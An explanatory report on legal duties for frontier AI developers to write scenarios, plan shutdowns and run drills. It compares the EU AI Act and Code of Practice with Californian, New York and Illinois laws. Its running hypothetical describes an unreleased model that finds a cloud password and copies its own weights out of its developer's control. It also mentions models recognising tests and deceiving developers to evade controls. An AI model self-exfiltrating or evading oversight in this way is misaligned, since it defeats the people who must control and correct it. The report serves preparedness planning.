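# Mandatory Scenario Planning and Stress Testing for Advanced AI

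## What a scenario-planning and stress-testing duty consists of

A scenario-planning and stress-testing duty would legally require companies that build the most capable AI models to work out how their models could cause a disaster, write a plan for each danger, and test whether their staff and safeguards would cope. Regulators already impose comparable duties on banks, nuclear power plants and airports. For AI, some laws contain parts of the duty and many proposals would add others, but no jurisdiction yet requires all of them.

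### Frontier models, weights and release

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming and operating a computer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers.

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight represents the strength of a connection in an artificial neural network, a web of simple processing units loosely inspired by brain cells. Training means adjusting the weights until the model does its tasks well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The developer first runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It then refines the model with smaller sets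 of data and feedback on its answers, and finally connects it to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser and filters against harmful content. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing.

A stored copy of an AI model does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. Developers run many copies at once, in their own data centres or on computers rented from cloud providers.

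Before a developer releases a model, its own staff may use it inside the company, and Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. On release, the developer may keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which lets it restrict or withdraw the model later, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. Internal use and published weights both affect the timing of the duty. Preparations that began only at release would come too late for an accident inside the company, and nobody can recall published weights, so the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

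A model can pose risks before it is released. In one hypothetical example, a developer has 40,000 business customers using its existing models. Its staff are testing a new, unreleased 2-terabyte model when the model starts copying itself to rented cloud computers outside the company. The company and all the numbers are invented, but the situation comes from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which mentions this kind of escape as something governments should be ready for.

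### The parts of the duty

Planners first write scenarios, each describing a chain of events from a first cause to a harm, and use them to test whether people and safeguards would cope. In a scenario for the invented developer, a tester might give the model a web browser, and the model might then find the password to a cloud account in an old file, upload its weights and start a second copy there. Planners can find gaps just by writing out the chain. Mengesha and colleagues point out that anyone who imagines such an escape happening today can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it.

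Each scenario then gets a worst-case analysis, an estimate of the most serious harm the hazard could cause if the safeguards fail, with the assumptions stated. The analyst might assume that the company's alarm fails to go off, and estimate how many copies of the model could be running by the time somebody notices. A societal review extends the estimate to people outside the company, and has to cover harm from the remedy as well as from the accident. If the developer can stop the escaped model only by switching off all its models, 40,000 businesses lose a service at once, and some of them may be hospitals or payment firms.

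Both estimates shape the plan for that risk. The plan includes a shutdown plan, which sets out the steps, powers and technical means for limiting, suspending or stopping a model, and a recovery plan for repairing harm, restoring services and deciding whether a stopped model may run again. It also needs triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that oblige someone to act. For example, an unexplained transfer of more than 100 gigabytes might oblige the engineer on duty to cut the network connection. Where a person would be too slow, the company can install a fail-safe, which puts the system into a safe state without waiting for a human decision.

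Tests and drills then show whether the plan works. In a tabletop exercise, staff or officials talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. In a live drill, they carry out the planned actions on real or copied systems. Outside reviewers check every step, because a company that writes its own scenarios and grades its own drills could be too lenient.

The order matters because mistakes in one part carry over to the next. If the scenario leaves out the cloud provider, the plan will probably lack the provider's emergency number. A drill based on that plan will not reveal the gap, though an outsider who knows how cloud companies work might notice it.

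The last part is revising the scenarios based on the results of drills, reviews and real incidents. Without revision, the other parts become outdated. Mengesha and colleagues cite the United States' National Planning Scenarios, a fixed set from the mid-2000s that kept shaping the government's list of needed capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes something that could happen, with or without a probability, whereas a forecast estimates what will probably happen, often as a single figure. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) preferred scenarios, drawing on experience as a planner at the oil company Shell. Wack argued that forecasts are often accurate, but that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the turning points, when a warning would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction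 of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Those forecasters had decades of data on recessions, but planners for advanced AI face deep uncertainty. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, defines this as a situation where the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences. According to Mengesha and colleagues, expert estimates of when AI will reach given abilities differ by orders of magnitude. If planners had to rank AI disasters by probability first, they might never start preparing for any of them.

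Scenario planning is a product of the Cold War. *Scenario planning*, published by SRI, a research institute that helped spread the technique, notes that it is widely credited to Herman Kahn of the American RAND Corporation. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described scenarios as detailed accounts of a "hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Most of the examples were military, such as a crisis that ends in war or a small war that grows into a larger one. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, add that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice in France at the same time. The Americans came to assign probabilities to their scenarios, while the French were more interested in what ought to happen.

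Shell's planners, who began their long-term studies in 1965, did neither. They wanted plausible stories that would break managers' habit of expecting more of the same. In 1971 and 1972, before the 1973 oil embargo, they described how power might shift from oil consumers to the producing countries, which might then cut production to suit themselves.

Their first attempts had been less useful. Wack recalls presenting top management with four internally consistent futures that covered a wide range, and finding that the managers could do nothing with them. The planners made progress once they studied what the main actors would want. Iran, for example, could expect its reserves to start shrinking within a decade, so it had reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. An AI developer under a legal duty could easily repeat the early mistake and file well-written scenarios that change no decision.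 Requiring a plan for each risk guards against that.

Scenarios also become less useful over time. Wilkinson and Kupers observe that managers grow attached to familiar scenarios and begin to confine their thinking to them. Shell now updates, replaces or discards its scenarios as needed.

### Stress tests and benchmarks

A stress test puts a model, a safeguard or an organisation under conditions much worse than normal and judges the result against a stated standard. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo, in *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), traces the idea to sixteenth-century engineers, who wanted to know whether a structure would break in a storm, earthquake or flood. Finance adopted it much later, and after the 2008 financial crisis American law made yearly stress tests compulsory for the largest banks. Van Loo also counts emergency exercises as stress tests, such as the full-scale one that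 every major American airport must hold at least once every three years.

AI developers report benchmark results more often than stress-test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, the same for every model, that yields a score, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. The score measures the model's ability under test conditions, which may differ from its performance in ordinary use, and it doesn't cover the company's own operations, such as its night shift. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world performance the evaluation gap. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The trained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more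 reliable models. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

Van Loo uses a medical comparison to distinguish modelling a risk from testing an organisation's response to it. A cardiologist can learn a good deal from a patient's blood, but puts the patient on a treadmill to see how the heart behaves under strain. The comparison also applies to benchmarks. A benchmark could measure how often the invented developer's model succeeds in moving a large file to an outside server. In a stress test, the copying would start at three in the morning on a public holiday, with one engineer on duty and the main alarm out of order, and the engineer would have to stop it within a set number of minutes.

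### The case for a duty, and the main doubt

A developer that prepares well pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, because most of the harm in a disaster would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace, and a company that delays a release to test further may lose customers to a less careful rival. Van Loo finds the same pattern in oil drilling and banking, where the gains go to the executives of a few companies and everyone shares the cost of a crisis. AI exposes an unusually wide public because a small number of models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one can reach people who have never heard of its developer.

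Some harms also leave no time to improvise. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the escaped model in the example needs about 27 minutes to send out a complete copy of its weights. That is too little time to find out which official may order a cloud provider to close an account. To estimate how general the problem is, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, such as cutting off a deployed model, against a range of AI crises. They judged that 12 would need preparation beforehand. That figure is weak evidence, since the team made the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice. Hurricane Katrina provides firmer evidence of the problems with improvising. When the storm struck New Orleans in 2005, the federal emergency agency FEMA had no detailed response plan, Van Loo writes, and had to devise procedures during the crisis. Firefighters spent days waiting in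 hotels, and the agency turned away truckloads of donated water.

The main doubt is that a plan for an unprecedented event may be guesswork. Britain planned for a pandemic, and influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020. But Mengesha and colleagues recount that the planners had not foreseen a virus that people without symptoms could spread, and the preparations failed against COVID-19. Planners for AI have much less experience than epidemiologists had. Mengesha and colleagues concede that where a government has never acted, ratings of whether a measure would be available and effective are "informed guesses". A bad plan can also be worse than none if it reassures people who should be worried.

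One reply is that planners don't need to guess the right disaster. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) recommends looking for actions that work across a vast range of plausible futures. For example, a rehearsed way to reach a cloud provider at night is useful whether a model copied itself, a thief stole its weights or an employee leaked them. British planners, by contrast, had prepared for one disease. The reply is sound on which preparations to choose, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will make them.

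American experience on that point is discouraging. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an eight-month exercise in which officials from 12 federal agencies and 12 states, along with 87 hospitals, practiced responding to a simulated pandemic that infected 110 million Americans. Van Loo reports that it revealed shortages of ventilators, needles and syringes, and that the same shortages recurred when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. The exercise had not examined how quickly the country could expand screening for the virus, which turned out to be a critical weakness. Before Hurricane Katrina, FEMA put off a hurricane exercise in New Orleans for more than five years and dropped some of the proposed scenarios. About 300 officials took part when it was finally held in 2004, but the final report came too late to bring about meaningful changes before the storm.

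Van Loo blames such failures partly on agencies that run the exercises voluntarily and design them to hide their weaknesses, and favours compulsory tests under outside supervision. There is little evidence that this would work. Disasters are rare and differ from one another, so nobody can say what a better exercise would have prevented. In the best studies, individuals such as pilots and student nurses performed better after practising emergencies in a simulator. Van Loo therefore presents the proposals for organisations as working hypotheses.

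## What the laws in force and companies' own policies already require

European and American laws on frontier AI require the largest developers to write down how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious accidents to a public authority, but none requires a developer to rehearse an emergency. The European Union comes closest to requiring scenario planning. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must write scenarios for every large-scale risk their models pose, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable.

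*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington that runs to June 2026, covers nine texts: six American state bills, the EU Code, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine call for a written safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework in some form. CSIS calls these four measures the minimum that all sides could accept. It attributes the similarity to many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups having advised on the various texts, so the agreement is weak evidence that the measures are the right ones.

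### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, can also designate models below that threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking about 18 models above the threshold. Only three were above 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws.

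The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. It states these duties broadly and leaves the details to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the four duties and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

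Most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission, from 2 August 2026, to fine companies that break them up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

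### From scenarios to a decision under the Code

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory starts by listing the risks its model poses. Four are compulsory:

- helping someone to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
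- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk on the list, but leaves their number and level of detail to the company. The Code's glossary requires only that the risk "might materialise" in a scenario, so a signatory could end a scenario when the harm occurs, without covering who would respond. The main limit on thin scenarios is the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Under that definition, the AI Office could reject a scenario too vague to guide a test.

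Several later steps depend on the scenarios, so a poor one can weaken the whole assessment. When testers try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, they must at least match the skill of the wrongdoers relevant to the scenario. The tests can therefore be much easier if the scenario features an amateur teenager rather than a criminal gang. A company can also skip outside evaluation of a new model that is as safe as one already assessed, but only if it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.

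Under Measure 3.3, the company uses the scenarios to model the risk by setting out how the AI model could lead to the harm. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages for a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". This leniency makes sense under deep uncertainty, when a precise figure could imply more accuracy than it has, but it also lets a company avoid giving figures for risks that it could have measured.

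Suppose the invented developer from the running example had signed the Code, and its planners had tested the model on each step of the escape scenario before the escape. The model found a usable cloud password in 10% of trials. Once it had one, it uploaded its weights half the time, and the company's alarm missed 20% of uploads. The chance that a trial ended in an unnoticed upload was therefore 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%. If the alarm were out of order, the chance would be 5%.

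Measure 4.1 requires the company to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The company compares its results with these tiers after adding a safety margin, which must allow for tests that understated the model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that someone might switch off or get around.

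Suppose the developer's next tier begins when a model can upload itself in 10% of trials, whether or not the alarm goes off. The measured rate is 5%, so without a margin the model is below the tier. If the planners double that rate to allow for weak testing, the model reaches the tier, and the company needs the stronger safeguards its framework prescribes for it.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must take whatever steps are necessary, such as restricting the model, keeping it off the market or recalling it. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. The measure covers use inside the company as well as sales, so it could apply to an unreleased model like the one in the example.

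This procedure's weakest point is that the company sets its own standard. The company has to justify its tiers and safety margin, but the Code sets no maximum probability for, say, an accident that kills a thousand people, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

### What the AI Office receives, and what the Code leaves out

Signatories must give the AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also provides the results of its risk modelling and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. For its most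 capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Whether the AI Office can make good use of these reports depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting warned in a statement accompanying the chapter that the office needed many more specialists, and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raised the threshold, officials would then have far less time for each set of scenarios.

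After an accident, the reporting deadline depends on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The Code counts a model's theft of its own weights as a cybersecurity breach, so the invented developer would have five days.

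The Code requires only part of a worst-case analysis. A company must compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk from a model whose full abilities testers have drawn out. Its safety margin must also allow for safeguards that fail. But the Code does not require an estimate of the worst harm that could follow.

The Code requires even less planning for the emergency itself. Signatories must name the people who manage the response to serious incidents and have a security team that can handle and recover from breaches. They also accept that they may have to withdraw or recall a model, but the Code does not require them to write down the steps for doing so, or to consider what would happen to hospitals and payment firms that rely on the model. It uses the term "trigger points" only for moments when a company must run extra tests, such as when training reaches a given amount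 of computing power. Where the risks call for it, companies must also carry out frequent red-teaming, in which friendly attackers probe their defences, but these exercises need not test whether staff know whom to call in an emergency.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

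SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An AI system that slowly damaged public trust in elections would fall outside this definition, although the EU Code might cover it.

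A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten topics. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it then applies
- how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it protects unreleased weights
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

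The law requires the company to describe what it does on each of the ten topics and then to do it, but sets no standard for any of them. A developer that promises to write scenarios therefore has to write them, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if it does not. Because a developer that never mentions scenarios breaks no promise, companies have a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it.

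Under SB 53, developers would also not have to report some serious near-disasters. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. If the invented developer's model copied itself to a rented computer and hurt nobody, the company would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the company to get around controls, and had done so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code, by contrast, requires a report for the copying alone if the breach is serious.

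New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model and uses the same definitions of a large developer and of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics. The company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

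New York's Department of Financial Services will also have an office dedicated to the law. Large developers must register with the office and share its costs. The office can make rules, so a new statute may not be needed to specify how detailed a framework must be. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul has suggested going further and requiring a "kill switch".

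Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. It goes beyond the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Registration with the state and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

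The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, shows how the audit would work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it may not catch a poor framework, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, which sets no standard for the quality of the risk assessment. The bill has the same penalties as New York's law and also allows 72 hours for incident reports.

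The states chose disclosure over detailed instructions partly because AI changes so quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a research institute in Washington, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be.

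Both arguments are stronger against rules that prescribe particular tests than against a duty to write scenarios. A named benchmark could be out of date in a year, while a company required to describe how a model might escape, and to update the description, would revise it as the technology changed. Lawmakers could also use the scenarios to see which dangers a company had considered and which it had missed.

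The US federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring reviews before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. The administration also wants a federal law that would override state rules. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so its requirements could disappear if Congress passed a weaker statute.

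### China

China requires checks on many AI services before release, but these mainly cover what a service tells its users, such as politically forbidden content. A model could pass them and still be able to copy itself. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The authorities can order a company to suspend a service that seriously breaks the rules, a more direct power than any in the three American state laws.

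In 2025 the Chinese government added AI safety to the risks in its national emergency plan. The plan organises the work of public authorities, so it could help them respond to an AI accident, but it does not by itself require developers to write scenarios or hold drills.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

The American laws mainly hold companies to their own promises, so much depends on what those promises are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them.

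The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment, including safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
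| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Of the four areas, risk identification is the closest to scenario planning, and it had the lowest median score. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They concentrated on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, much as the British pandemic planners had concentrated on influenza. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how severity would be measured.

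The frameworks would also give little help in an emergency, such as an engineer discovering the escaped model at night. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of measures they had ready. On major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

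These results have limits. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the earlier work that produced the benchmark, and a standard drawn from nuclear power was bound to produce low marks in such a young industry. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company might do more or less in practice than it promised. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. The gap between 18% and 54% is better evidence than the low marks alone because it depends less on what nuclear operators do, since each commitment behind the higher figure had already been made by at least one AI company.

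The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites. It found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

The SaferAI scores date from December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, and companies have had reasons to rewrite their frameworks since then. The EU Code requires measurable tiers and scenarios, which should make frameworks more specific, but SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their commitments, which could lead them to write vaguer ones. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so outsiders can at least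 see when a company drops a commitment.

### The rules compared with the parts of the duty

The table below compares the European and American rules with the parts of a full scenario-planning duty. "Required" means the text explicitly mandates that part. "Implied" means a company could hardly comply without doing some of it, and "absent" means a company could comply without doing any of it.

Some of the table's entries are matters of judgement. The state laws imply scenarios because a company can't tell whether a capability could cause a catastrophe without some idea of how the catastrophe would happen. They do not imply a worst-case analysis, since a company only has to assess whether harm could pass the legal threshold, not by how much. The table lists a shutdown plan as implied because a company that explains how it responds to critical incidents would probably have to mention limiting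 or stopping a model, but none of the three laws requires the technical means for a full shutdown. California and New York require companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but do not require them to use any.

| Part of the duty | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Illinois law (in stages from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
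| Scenarios | Implied | Required | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Worst-case analysis | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Societal review | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Outside review | Absent | Required, with exceptions | Absent | Absent | Required from 2028 |
| Shutdown plan | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Recovery plan | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
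| Drills | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

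## Choosing and writing the scenarios

A good set of scenarios includes accidents that planners would not have thought of first, but is small enough that they can write and test a plan for each one. Measure 2.2 of the EU Code leaves the choice of scenarios to the company, so planners need a method for choosing them.

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments vary a few basic features of a crisis and find a scenario for each combination. Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which they diagram who controls what and then work out how each control could fail. Either method should keep planners from just writing down the disasters they already fear, which is what American and British planners did before 2020.

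### The American and British scenario sets

The United States' *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) was meant to cover the range of emergency needs with a "minimum number" of credible scenarios, according to its introduction. It contains 15. GAO (2005), the audit agency of the US Congress, counted 12 terrorist attacks among them, alongside an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, were left out because the developers believed that responders already had well-tested ways of handling such events, or that another scenario covered the same needs. Some state and local officials doubted that such a list was a sound basis for planning.

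Mengesha and colleagues argue that the set skewed the government's list of needed capabilities towards terrorism. The damage was probably limited, judging by GAO's figures. Officials broke the scenarios down into more than 1,600 tasks, picked out about 300 critical ones, and grouped these under 36 capabilities. Thirty of the capabilities were useful in natural and accidental disasters as well as attacks, since search and rescue, for example, is much the same after a bomb as after an earthquake. The needs differed most in prevention. An AI developer whose scenarios all involved thieves might therefore still have a good emergency contact list, but it would probably spend its prevention budget on keeping outsiders out and neglect limits on what its own model could access.

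Choosing the right scenario was not enough. The American set of scenarios already included a major hurricane when Katrina struck in August 2005, but the storm still exposed gaps in the country's preparedness, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009).

Britain's planners made a different mistake by treating their influenza scenario as representative of all pandemics, which left them without a scenario for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. They represented each group of risks by a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", and had two for infectious disease. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the 2019 versions assumed 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only 200 from any other new disease. The lower figure came from the 2002 and 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. The inquiry rejects the defence that nobody could have foreseen such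 a coronavirus, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks.

The influenza scenario also left out anything the government might do to slow the disease, on the grounds that the effect would be hard to predict. The inquiry found that officials came to treat mass illness as inevitable and gave too little thought to testing, tracing and isolation. If an AI scenario likewise includes no chance for anyone to intervene, planners will prepare to clean up after the accident and may never ask how to stop it.

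Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. But the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended a range of scenarios for each risk after reviewing the British method in 2021. It also advised officials to give less weight to likelihood, which is hard to judge for rare events. The inquiry agreed with both recommendations.

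Likelihood is an even worse guide to AI accidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that the British assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, like a slow social trend, rather than one that could cause a sudden emergency. An official could follow these rules correctly and never write a scenario about an escaped model.

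### Selecting scenarios for variety

Mengesha and colleagues started with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks or accidents, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they set three yes-or-no questions, called axes, before collecting any scenarios.

| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the capability in few hands or many? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
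| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Is the capability in few hands or many? |
| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the capability in few hands or many? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

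Three yes-or-no axes give eight combinations per class. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination, ignoring likelihood and preferring the more severe scenario where several fitted. Four classes would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The escape in the running example fits one of the eight loss-of-control combinations: a single company has the model, the harm is tangible, and AI has not begun to improve itself. Changing one answer at a time produces scenarios that planners might otherwise miss. If many people already had the weights, no company could switch the model off. If the escaped copies could improve themselves, the developer's test results would soon understate their abilities.

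The choice of axes still introduces bias, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, and another team would choose differently. But because the table shows the axes, critics can see the bias and object, for instance, that no axis covers whether the developer cooperates with the authorities.

The next step is to rate what a government could do in each scenario. The team listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. A rater divides the scenario into moments and finds the earliest one at which a well-meaning government would know that it should use the capability and be able to do so. The rater then answers five questions, giving reasons before scores:

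- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- How much would it help, on a three-point scale?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How serious are the side effects, on a three-point scale?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?

The government then ranks the capabilities by whatever decision rule it prefers. In the pilot, mobilising public institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But cutting off a deployed model ranked first when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis.

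The pilot also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far, with no substitute for any of them. Biological scenarios needed far fewer. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control but only 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do some of the work. Scenarios within one class differed from each other about as much as the classes did, which suggests that one scenario per class would be too few.

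These results do little more than show what the method can produce. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A complete exercise with 28 scenarios would cover 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, with up to five answers for each. Which capabilities the team rated could also have affected the findings, since a list with more medical measures might have made biological crises look harder to handle.

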